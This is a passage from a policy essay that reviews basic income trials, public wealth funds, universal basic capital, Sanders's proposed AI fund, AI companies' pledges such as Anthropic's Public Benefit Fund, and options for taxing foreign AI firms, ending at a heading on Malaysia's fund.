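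Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, although the money would have let them search longer for a better one. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Their wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level. *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, emphasises that the results differed by age. People in their twenties worked a little under two hours less a week and spent most of that time on education, while the payments had no detectable effect on employment among people aged 30 to 40. Vivalt and colleagues treat the evidence on education as only suggestive, since recipients earned no more degrees than the comparison group.

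The German charity Mein Grundeinkommen funded a trial with donations from about 140,000 people. Starting in 2021, 122 participants received €1,200 a month for three years (DIW Berlin, *Basic Income Pilot Project*). *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 of them with 1,580 people who received no payments. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and were not unemployed at the start. Recipients were just as likely to have a job, and reported working about 1.3 hours less a week. The government lost about €90 a month in taxes and social contributions per recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, though with so few recipients the true figure could be zero. Unlike the Americans, the Germans were still significantly happier at the end, according to a WU Vienna news story (*Empirical Research*, 2025).

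In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month instead of their basic unemployment benefit, which was worth about the same. They were no better off while they had no job, but they could keep the payment if they found one and no longer had to look for work to receive it. In the first year they worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group's average of 49 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but Verho and colleagues can't separate this from a benefit reform that affected the two groups differently. *Basic income experiment* (2020), a summary by the Finnish benefits agency Kela, also reports that recipients had better mental wellbeing and felt more economically secure. The trial suggests that removing conditions does little harm, but that stronger incentives don't help much when people's main problem is a lack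 of skills.

### A whole state on a permanent payment

Alaska provides the best evidence on a permanent payment, because almost every resident has received a yearly dividend since 1982. It was $331 in 1984 and $2,072 in 2015. Since there is no similar group of Alaskans without the dividend, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted average of other states that resembled it before 1982. It finds that the dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Some of the added part-time workers may have cut their hours, while others may not have worked before.

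Jones and Marinescu suspect that two effects of Alaska's dividend on employment offset each other. Going by studies of lottery winners, the extra money alone should have reduced the share of people with jobs by about 1.7 percentage points. But recipients spent some of it locally, which should have raised the share by about 1 point. A national basic income might not have this second effect, because a tax-funded payment would reduce some people's spending while raising others', whereas the money for Alaska's dividend came from oil and investments.

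### Why the trials say little about an economy short of jobs

People may respond differently to payments they know will end. Few would give up a career for three years of payments, because they would struggle to return to it, but more might if the payments were permanent. Permanent payments might also give people the confidence to start a long degree or a business. A trial with a thousand recipients is too small to change what employers offer or landlords charge, and Bernhard and colleagues say the effects at a larger scale are hard to predict.

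The trials also took place while employers were hiring. *Key Findings*, OpenResearch's summary of its Texas and Illinois trial, reports that employment rose over the three years from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the comparison group, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The payment came on top of household income, which averaged $29,900 at the start. If there were few jobs, many people would have to live on the payment alone, perhaps for decades, and no trial in a rich country has shown how they would cope.

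A small fall in work would be less worrying in those circumstances. If there are 1.4 job seekers for each vacancy, someone who stops looking makes room for somebody else. Dynan and colleagues make a similar point about their scenario with lasting job losses. The trials tested how much payments reduce work, which mattered most when labour was scarce. If labour were plentiful, it would matter more whether the payment was large enough and reliable.

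### Free services instead of cash

Some of the money could go to universal basic services, under which governments would provide everyone with essentials such as health care, education, transport, internet access and housing, free or at low cost. Jonathan Portes, Howard Reed and Andrew Percy drew up a plan for Britain at University College London in 2017. It included free local transport, basic phone and internet access, meals for households short of food, and new rent-free social housing. They estimated the cost at about 2.3% of GDP, far less than a basic income, partly because only people who needed the housing and meals would use them.

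The case for free services over cash is strongest where people's needs differ widely. Suppose one person in a hundred needs $100,000 of hospital treatment this year. Giving all hundred people $1,000 costs as much as treating the patient, but leaves the patient $99,000 short. Private insurance can also spread this cost, but insurers have reason to avoid customers who are likely to fall ill. Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, so Dynan and colleagues expect large job losses to increase the pressure for public insurance.

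Services also protect people when supply can't keep up with demand. If everyone in a city with too few flats received another $1,000 a month, tenants would bid against each other and landlords would collect part of the money. Building public housing would add to the supply. Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran found a similar effect in Mexican villages, where the government gave some households boxes of food and others cash. Free food lowered local food prices by about 4%, while cash raised them only slightly. Cash seems to cause little inflation where traders can bring in more goods, but it is harder to add flats in a city centre.

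Cash, however, lets people decide what they need, which they know better than officials do. A free bus pass is useless to someone in a village without buses, but the same money would help pay for a car. Recipients who dislike a free clinic or school may have no affordable alternative. The quality of services can also decline gradually without a vote, while everyone notices a cut in a monthly payment. A sensible mix would probably provide health care and education as services, build housing where it is scarce, and use cash for food, clothes and most other things. Teaching and care would also keep many people in paid work.

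### Work without the money

A basic income replaces pay, but many people want more than money from a job. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey in which the policy analyst Bharat Ramamurti asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots doing almost any job better and more cheaply than people. Two-thirds thought this would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21% thought it would be mostly good. Asked how people should then get an income, 39% preferred a guaranteed public job for anyone who wanted one, 31% chose a monthly cash payment to every adult, and 24% were not sure. Younger people leaned more towards jobs. These answers about an imaginary economy can't show how people would vote in a real one.

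In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues describe the experiment that Dynan and colleagues cite, which involved 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The researchers gave some refugees a part-time job for two months, walking around their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. Others received the same money just for answering weekly surveys, and a comparison group got a small fee. The job raised an index of psychological wellbeing by 0.21, while the cash raised it by 0.06, too little to rule out chance. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the comparison group.

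After eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay, and most of those would also turn down about $2.50 for an easier task. Hussam and colleagues looked for the reason and found that people with the job felt more valuable to their families, with little sign that having company or the job's usefulness to the community explained the gains.

The researchers warn against applying the results elsewhere, because Bangladesh bars the refugees from formal employment, most had fled mass violence, and the job was easy and took about two and a half hours a day. But the camp, unlike Texas and Germany, resembles an economy short of jobs, since only 11% of the refugees had worked in the previous month. Cash did little for wellbeing there, which suggests that a basic income may not replace everything that work provides.

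The harm of being without work may also depend on what other people expect. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who had been working reported no change. The unemployed had no job before or after retiring, but nobody expected them to have one once they were pensioners. If most people lived on a basic income, not working might come to seem as normal as retirement does now. That could take a generation, and people who had built their lives around a career would find the change hardest.

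A government could pay every adult enough to survive without a job and also offer a public job to anyone who wanted one. If every adult received $12,000 a year, a public job paying another $28,000 would bring a worker's income to $40,000. Ten million such jobs would cost $280 billion a year in wages, compared with $400 billion if the jobs paid the full $40,000.

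## Spreading ownership: public funds and personal shares

A basic income leaves the machines with their owners and relies on the government to keep taxing them. Governments could instead give citizens some of the machines, usually as company shares. With a public wealth fund, the state holds the shares and either pays the income to citizens or spends it on public services. With universal basic capital (UBC), each citizen holds shares in their own account. Both are forms of predistribution, since people would receive the income as owners.

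A government that collects 21% of a company's profits in tax is in roughly the same financial position as a shareholder who owns 21% of the company and has no vote. But a shareholder is still entitled to dividends if the company moves abroad, and may also be able to vote on what it does.

### How much control citizens would have

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank schemes by how much control they give citizens over capital. Philanthropy ranks lowest, since owners give money away because other owners expect it of them. A basic income gives citizens slightly more control, because they elect the governments that tax and regulate companies. With a public fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder. With universal basic capital (UBC), citizens cast the votes and collect the dividends themselves. In the highest-ranked scheme, each citizen would own physical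 equipment fitted with a "kill switch" that could shut it down or even destroy it. People without jobs could then stop production, much as strikers do. Trammell and Ho use the kill switch to illustrate the principle, and accept that fitting one to critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous.

They also note that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of people with a few shares each. Small investors in American companies vote only about 30% of their shares, while institutions vote about 90%.

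Even if control is valuable, the state need not provide it. People could use a basic income to buy shares or a small farm, or buy nothing and trust that the next payment will come. Trammell and Ho compare giving people income or capital to giving poor people cash or food stamps. They see a case for handing out capital directly if people would save too little or invest badly, or if a large fund could invest more cheaply and in private companies that small savers can't get into. Concentrated ownership may also be dangerous, since a few very rich people with autonomous drones could dominate everyone else.

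The danger of ownership becoming more concentrated is also a reason to stop people from selling their shares, even if they are good investors. Someone who sells gets the full price but bears only a tiny part of the resulting harm, so everyone might sell even though most would have preferred that nobody did.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that UBC would lose its effect on inequality if people could sell or accumulate holdings. In Russia, ownership became concentrated quickly after the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992. Prices were soaring and many people needed money, so they sold their vouchers for a few dollars, and managers and well-connected investors gained control of much of Russian industry. A ban on sales would also have to cover loans against future payments, because they have the same effect as selling. But it would hurt people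 who urgently needed the money, for example for medical treatment. In 1994 the economist John Roemer suggested a compromise in which citizens could exchange special coupons for shares, but not for cash.

### Whether the payments keep up

A basic income keeps up with the economy only if the law requires it, whereas Growiec and colleagues point out that payments from universal basic capital grow automatically with the capital stock. If citizens own a tenth of all capital and the stock triples, their holdings triple too.

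This assumes that citizens' capital grows as fast as everyone else's, which depends on how much they take out:

growth of the fund = return on its shares − share of the fund paid out

If shares return 8% a year and a public fund pays out 5%, the fund grows by 3% a year, while the wealth of rich owners who reinvest everything grows by 8%. After 20 years, the fund would have grown 1.8-fold and their wealth 4.7-fold, so the fund would have shrunk by 61% relative to their wealth. Recipients would get payments 81% higher than at the start, but the public would have less control. A fund that never bought shares in new companies would fall behind even faster.

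### Shares as insurance

According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood also see UBC as insurance, because nobody knows whether AI will make workers poorer. Suppose the 52-year-old insurance adjuster on $70,000 a year receives $20,000 of shares before anyone knows the answer. If AI disappoints, the shares might lose half their value, but she keeps her salary. If AI takes over her work and she can earn only $30,000 elsewhere, the shares might be worth 20 times as much, or $400,000. A yearly payout of 4% would then give her $16,000, replacing 40% of her lost pay.

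The insurance works because the shares gain value when her wages fall. She has to own them early, since share prices rise as soon as investors expect higher profits. If the government waited until she lost her job and then gave her $20,000 of shares, a 4% payout would be only $800 a year. Investors already value several AI companies at more than a trillion dollars, so it may already be too late to capture some of the gains.

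She would also need the right shares. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, AI developers' share of income may jump and then fall back, while owners of computers and robots eventually receive nearly everything. A fund that held only AI developers could pay well early on and poorly later, when many more people needed it. A broad index that included chipmakers, power companies and manufacturers would be safer insurance, though it would rise less if the developers kept their lead.

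### Sanders's fund

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious American proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The government would then own half of each company, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares, and the fund could neither sell them nor bail out AI companies.

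Companies could give the government a stake without spending cash. A company with 100 shares could issue another 100 to the government, which would halve the fraction of the company that each existing share represents. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, including people who own shares through retirement accounts.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in a press release that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A more cautious 4% payout would be $280 billion, or about $820 for each of about 342 million residents. Paying every adult $1,000 a month, as in the basic income example, would take an $81 trillion fund at a 4% payout, nearly 12 times as large.

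The source of the cash is also unclear. Sanders expects the companies to pay dividends, but they would have to pay their other shareholders the same amount per share. Paying the fund $350 billion a year would therefore cost them $700 billion a year. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that technology companies pay out far less than 5% and reinvest most of their profits. If the fund sold shares instead, it would lose votes. Selling 5% of its holdings each year would reduce a 50% stake to about 30% after ten years.

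Cameron's conclusion that the government can't both vote the shares and spend the proceeds for long is too strong, because the fund could use its votes to demand dividends, and companies tend to pay more as they mature. But higher dividends would leave less for investment and so probably slow growth. The $7 trillion estimate also uses share prices from before the transfer, and investors might pay less for a company after the government took half of it to slow it down.

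The idea is more popular than its prospects in Congress suggest. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults in which 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Stanciuc notes that question wording can affect the answers, and taking shares from someone else is easy to support. Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders was still campaigning in December, when he called AI a "national emergency" (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*).

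### The Trump administration

President Trump has supported public stakes in AI companies without putting forward a plan. In 2025 he ordered officials to draft proposals for a national wealth fund. According to the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, the White House realised that a fund would need Congress and began buying into companies one at a time. Cato counts 41 companies, though 22 of the deals had only been announced. The government has committed about $10 billion, mostly for a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

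In June, Trump said that stakes in AI companies could make the American public "a partner". In November he said he would have "loved" a stake in the AI chipmaker Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) reports that he had made no decision. None of his administration's stakes pays anything directly to citizens.

If the government bought shares instead of taking them, it would have to borrow, because it runs a deficit. Borrowing $1 trillion at 4.5% to buy shares that returned 7% would earn $25 billion a year after interest, or about $73 per resident, and taxpayers would bear any losses. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) notes that economists on the left and right have warned about funding a national wealth fund with debt.

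### What the AI companies offer

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could hold various assets and pay the returns directly to people. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the company has not decided who would pay for the fund. In July, reports said that Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI if other leading AI companies gave similar stakes. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected the idea.

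Zuckerman suspects that a public fund may serve to protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if it restricted the company. Giving up a 5% stake might therefore be a good bargain for OpenAI even if it had no interest in sharing its gains.

Anthropic has made a more definite offer. On 18 October it said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. The company might use the fund to support charities, give money to particular groups or help workers affected by AI. Anthropic's market value was $1.72 trillion on 4 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investors' site. At that price the stake was worth $86 billion, or about $250 per American resident. Paying out 4%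 a year would give each resident about $10 annually.

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the shares to the stake for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline but says it will publish the thresholds. If the value rose tenfold, the fund could reach 15% if each threshold were 50% above the last, or 41% if the thresholds were spaced at half the original baseline.

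About 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes, including the founders' promise to give away 80% of their own shares and a scheme that matches employees' donations. But the founders and employees would choose who received their part. The fund would be a limited liability company owned by Anthropic. Such companies have fewer disclosure duties than a foundation and don't have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, according to an AP story on Boston 25 News. Citizens would have no say in the fund, so it counts as philanthropy on Trammell and Ho's scale.

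| Scheme | Assets | Value per recipient | Yearly income at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,500 per resident | $820 |
| Anthropic's 5%, if everyone shared it equally | $86 billion | $250 per resident | $10 |
| All shares pledged by Anthropic, its founders and its employees, on the same terms | $344 billion | $1,000 per resident | $40 |
| Existing federal stakes, at cost | $10 billion | $29 per resident | $1 |

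### The windfall clause

Pledges like Anthropic's have a precursor in the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. It is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. The company would sign while such profits were unlikely, so the promise would cost little to make. In the proposal's illustrative schedule, the company would give away nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

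With world output at roughly $125 trillion a year, a company with annual profits of $500 billion would give away less than $4 billion under the clause. One with profits of $2.5 trillion would give away about $261 billion, or some $32 for each person on Earth. The clause would raise large sums only if one company became far more profitable than any today. It would raise much less if many companies shared the gains.

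OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead. Such a promise is a weaker safeguard if the company can renegotiate it as it gets richer than if outsiders can enforce it.

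### Shares and computing power in exchange for public help

Governments could also bargain for a stake in AI companies, which need land, electricity and permits that public authorities can help provide. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped create them. Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, says that developers have applied to connect another 315 data-centre projects to the grid, and that Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033. A company might willingly give up shares for an earlier connection. Byrne also cites a King's College London poll in which only 7% of the public expected AI's benefits to be shared fairly.

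The "AI homestead" proposed in the CSIS essay is named after the nineteenth-century US law that gave settlers public land. It would do more to spread the means of earning a living from AI than to spread AI profits. Americans would get training vouchers and a right to share in the value of their personal data. Some federally supported AI ventures would have to give workers equity. To get major federal permits, owners of large data centres would have to contribute computing power to local pools, which entrepreneurs, schools and community colleges could use at below-market prices. CSIS proposes this as a policy idea, not a bill.

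In 2024 Altman suggested a more universal version, in which everyone would receive a share of an AI model's computing power to use, sell or donate. If an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour, ten hours a month are worth $240 a year. Someone with a business idea might earn far more by using the hours, but most people would probably sell them, so for them the grant would be a complicated way to receive cash. Chips also lose value quickly, so a grant of hardware would need frequent renewal. Data rights would give individuals almost no bargaining power unless they negotiated together, because one person's data adds very little to a model trained on data from billions of people.

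### Personal accounts

The United States already gives some children shares. The government puts $1,000 in a "Trump Account" for each child born from 2025 to 2028, according to CNN's *Elon Musk says he will give a SpaceX share*. Musk has promised every American child one share in his company SpaceX, worth about $146 in October, but hasn't said how he would distribute them.

Cannon proposes similar accounts for adults in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (2026). The government would deposit $1,000 to $5,000 in each account and invest it in a technology index fund, according to The News International's *New plan would let Americans share in AI gains through stock accounts* (2026). The deposits would cost $270 billion to $1.35 trillion and, at a 4% payout, pay each adult $40 to $200 a year.

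Such accounts need decades to produce much income. At a return of 7% after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 in 18 years and $81,000 in 65. The accounts could make today's babies considerably richer in old age, but would do little for an adjuster who lost her job in 2030, unless AI shares rose enormously.

### What Alaska and Norway have kept

Alaska has protected its fund's capital better than the payments to residents. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to require that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into the fund and be invested, not spent. But the yearly dividend is set by ordinary law. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the governor cut it roughly in half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators had to approve the money annually, and since 2018 they have also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services. The dividend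 was $1,000 in 2025, less than half what it had been ten years earlier. Its popularity may have kept it from being abolished, but did not protect it from other demands on the budget.

Norway spends money from its fund on public services and pays citizens nothing directly. Under a 2001 rule, the government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return, now 3% a year. By August 2026 the fund held well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman. Three per cent of that is about $11,700 a year, close to the $12,000 basic income that would be so expensive in the United States. Sanders's fund would hold about a nineteenth as much per person.

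Norway's rule is a political agreement that parliament could abandon, but it has survived several changes of government and a 23% loss in 2008. It helped that the parties broadly agreed and that there were no individual cheques for politicians to promise to increase. Norway also started saving before voters relied on the money. Both places began with a resource that the state owned or could tax heavily, whereas private investors already own the AI companies. Sanders argues that AI is similarly public because it draws on humanity's collective knowledge, but that could be said of most industries.

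### The state as owner and regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with shares is like a referee with a stake in one of the teams. If the Pentagon owns part of one supplier and a rival offers a better price, officials have a reason to choose the worse offer. Public ownership could also weaken safety rules. If a rule reduced the value of AI companies by $100 billion, a fund with half the shares would lose $50 billion, or about $146 per resident.

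Corporate taxes already give the government an interest in profits, so this conflict isn't new. A large stake would strengthen it, and a yearly cheque would make voters aware of it. Norway reduces the problem by investing only abroad and holding no more than 10% of the votes in any company. A country that wanted AI shares mainly for income could adopt the same limit. Sanders wants the votes as well, so that the public can stop harmful AI development. Ordinary laws can do that without the government buying or taking shares, though a shareholder can learn of a company's plans earlier and act without new legislation.

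### Volatile companies

AI shares can lose value quickly. Anthropic's 5% stake would have been worth about $50 billion at the share price's low on 25 November, and nine days later it was worth $86 billion. Nvidia lost $1.5 trillion in market value in less than two weeks that month after a scandal involving its chief executive, according to Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026). The shares recovered much of the loss after Trump pressed the board to reinstate the chief executive.

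If AI companies lost value, people's payments from the fund would fall. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but it could still face pressure to rescue the companies after a permanent collapse, even though the bill bans using the fund for bailouts. Basing payments on the fund's average value over five years would soften a short crash. If a $7 trillion fund halved in value for one year, payments would fall by 10%. If the loss were permanent, payments would reflect all of it within five years.

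A fund that owned shares in thousands of companies, as Norway's does, would be steadier. It would also insure workers better if AI profits went to companies that nobody now thinks of as AI companies.

### Whether the government could take the shares

Critics of Sanders's bill also object that it would violate property rights and drive investment abroad. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation, and requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population unless it is a tax on income. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* describes the transfer as a remittance tax, and calling it a tax on an activity may help the government argue that it is not a direct tax on property. No court has ruled on a tax that takes half of a company's shares, and a challenge could last for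 years, during which investors might avoid the industry.

Companies could also try to leave before the tax applied. The bill contains rules against that. Growiec and colleagues cite a proposal that would make leaving less useful by basing each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so that a foreign company selling AI to Americans would owe as much as a local one with the same sales.

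Negotiated stakes are easier to defend, but the government still needs legal authority to take them. In 2015 a federal judge found that it had lacked the authority to demand nearly 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. An appeals court later dismissed that part of the case because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring it.

### Who casts the votes

A president who controlled half the votes in every large AI company would have power that no president has had over an industry in peacetime. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by having Congress draw up a bipartisan list of candidates for the commission and the Senate confirm them. Formal independence may not be enough, since in 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission although the law allowed removal only for misconduct or neglect.

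Owning half of a company's shares might not give the public half the votes, because some founders hold special shares with ten votes each. Suppose a founder has 14 such shares and other investors have 86 ordinary shares with one vote each. If the company issued 100 ordinary shares to the government, the public would own half the company but cast only 31% of the votes.

Norway's fund votes according to published principles, and for years it excluded some companies on ethical grounds. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions, partly because it feared the rules would force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. Even a careful owner can find it hard to follow its principles when a few companies make up much of its wealth. Citizens voting through their own accounts would be harder for a government to control, but since most small investors don't vote, founders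 and large institutions would usually decide the outcome.

### Unequal skill with money

If people managed their own capital, equal shares would become unequal. Andreas Fagereng and colleagues found in Norwegian tax records that richer people earned persistently higher returns, even on similar kinds of assets. At a 7% annual return, $20,000 grows to about $152,000 in 30 years, compared with about $65,000 at 4%. Fees, fraud and panic selling could widen the gap.

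A single low-cost index fund for everyone would remove most of these differences but give people less choice. People can also lose track of their accounts. Britain set up Child Trust Funds for children born between September 2002 and the start of 2011, and put £250 or more into most of them. By 2025 about 750,000 young adults had not claimed theirs, which held a little over £2,000 on average. The government could have made claims unnecessary by paying the money straight into their bank accounts when they turned 18.

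## Countries that own little of the AI industry

Many of the people who gain from AI live in the United States, so the US government can tax them, and Americans who want it to can vote for that. A government elsewhere may face similar job losses while most of the profits go to foreign shareholders it cannot tax. Its displaced workers cannot vote in the country where those shareholders live.

### How output can grow while residents get poorer

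Growiec and colleagues allow for this by counting only the part of capital and AI income that residents own. Leaving out taxes:

residents' income = wages + (1 − foreign share of capital) × capital income + (1 − foreign share of AI) × AI income

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to capital, and foreigners own a tenth of the capital. Residents receive 96. Firms then adopt AI that runs in local data centres. Output rises to 110, but wages fall to 45, capital still earns 40 and the owners of the AI collect 25. If foreigners own 90% of the AI, residents receive 45 in wages, 36 from capital and 2.5 from AI. Their total income is 83.5, which is 13% less than before even though the country produces 10% more.

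If residents had owned all the AI, they would have received 106. Their government could have replaced the 15 that workers lost and still had 10 left over. With foreign owners, the government would have to take 56% of what those owners earn from the AI just to get residents back to 96.

GDP figures can hide the loss, because a foreign-owned data centre's profits count towards the GDP of the country where it stands. Inequality figures can hide it too. Growiec and colleagues note that foreign ownership may reduce a country's measured inequality, because the richest winners live elsewhere, but only by making the country poorer.

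The result depends heavily on the price of AI. If competition or free downloadable models cut the AI owners' income from 25 to 5, the other 20 would stay with local firms and their customers. Residents would then receive 101.5, more than before. Low prices may therefore help such countries more than any tax on expensive AI.

### Countries that export office work

Some countries could lose income even if nobody there used AI. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with software, the bank keeps the savings, an AI company collects the fee and the Philippines loses the wages. According to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat*, outsourced office work employs nearly 2 million Filipinos and brings in about $40 billion a year, more than 8% of GDP, and around 70% of the business comes from North America. In India, outsourcing employs nearly 6 million people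 and generates about 7% of GDP.

The clearest sign of trouble is a fall in call centre employment. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, estimates that call centres worldwide employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The most recent fall was the steepest.

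In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work. Since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing. Only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

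In the Philippines, however, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures cited by the economist J.C. Punongbayan in *AI was supposed to kill this industry*.

Both sets of figures could be right. Revelio found that the decline began in rich countries, and a company that closes a call centre in Ohio may move part of the work to Manila and automate the rest. The Philippine total also includes business services other than call centres and ends in 2025, before Revelio's steepest fall. Punongbayan adds that hiring might have been stronger without AI. The industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this is partly a correction of an overambitious target and doesn't by itself prove that AI is causing job losses.

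CNA reports that India's largest computing firms added only 17 employees between them in the first nine months of the 2025/26 financial year, and Tata Consultancy Services cut 12,000 jobs last year, the most in its history. So far the evidence fits a hiring slowdown better than a collapse, and AI may not be the only cause. American politicians are also trying to bring call centres home, which could discourage companies from expanding in the Philippines.

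### Taxing foreign AI companies

Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office. A company can sell AI over the internet without one. Suppose an American developer sells $1 billion of AI services a year to Malaysians, makes $300 million on them and reports the profit in the United States. The main options would raise very different amounts:

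| Tool | How it works | Yearly revenue for Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax of 6% | Customers pay it on top of the price | $60 million |
| Digital services tax of 3% | Large digital companies pay it on their local revenue | $30 million |
| The OECD's "Pillar One" plan | Customers' countries tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above 10% of revenue | $12 million, at Malaysia's 24% corporate rate |
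| 15% global minimum tax | A country tops up low taxes on profits reported there | Nothing |

Even the largest of these comes to less than $2 per Malaysian. Malaysia has taxed foreign online services since 2020, initially at 6% (SoyaCincau, 2025). But much of the money comes from Malaysian customers, because sellers can add the tax to their prices. Malaysia gets a share of foreign profits only if sellers absorb some of the tax.

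Digital services taxes are more clearly aimed at foreign companies, and the United States has fought them. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks. General sales taxes are easier to defend. Most tax specialists think a value-added tax doesn't discriminate, because it applies equally to imports and local products, but Bloomberg Government's *How Do US-Asia Trade Agreements Affect DSTs, FDDEI and VAT?* notes that the Trump administration disagrees.

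Pillar One was meant to replace digital services taxes with a shared rule, but the talks stalled. In May 2026 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, hoped for no more than a "shared understanding" of the problem by the end of the year (Bloomberg Tax, *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End*, 2026). At the end of October, countries were still asking the OECD for a plan to continue the work (Law360, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*). Some governments would rather change tax treaties, and in August they backed a United Nations convention that would require countries to renegotiate them (Law360, *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*).

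A tax on local sales would do little for the Philippines. When American clients replace Filipino workers with AI, the customers and the profits are both in America, so the US government would collect any such tax.

### The global minimum tax in 2026

The minimum tax applies to multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million. If a company pays less than 15% on its profits in some country, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If that country doesn't, the company's home country can collect the money, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can.

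Trump withdrew the United States from the global minimum tax agreement in January 2025, and Congress then considered retaliatory taxes (Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*). To save the rest of the agreement, 147 countries and territories accepted a compromise in January 2026. American companies no longer face top-up taxes from their home country or from third countries, but they still owe those charged by the countries where they earn their profits (Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*).

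Top-up taxes are still useful to countries with data centres. If an American company reports a $1 billion profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, the country can collect another 10%, or $100 million. But the standard rules exempt some profit, eventually an amount equal to 5% of payroll and of the value of buildings and equipment. If the data centre is worth $10 billion, $500 million of the profit is exempt and the top-up falls to $50 million.

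The compromise also gave low-tax countries less reason to collect the top-up tax from American companies. Waiving it used to save companies little, because another country would collect the money instead. That threat is now smaller for American companies, though the United States has its own minimum tax on their foreign profits. In *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, Tim Sarson lists the loss of domestic top-ups among the ways the system could still unravel, but thinks the compromise has made this less likely.

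### Malaysia's proposed AI fund

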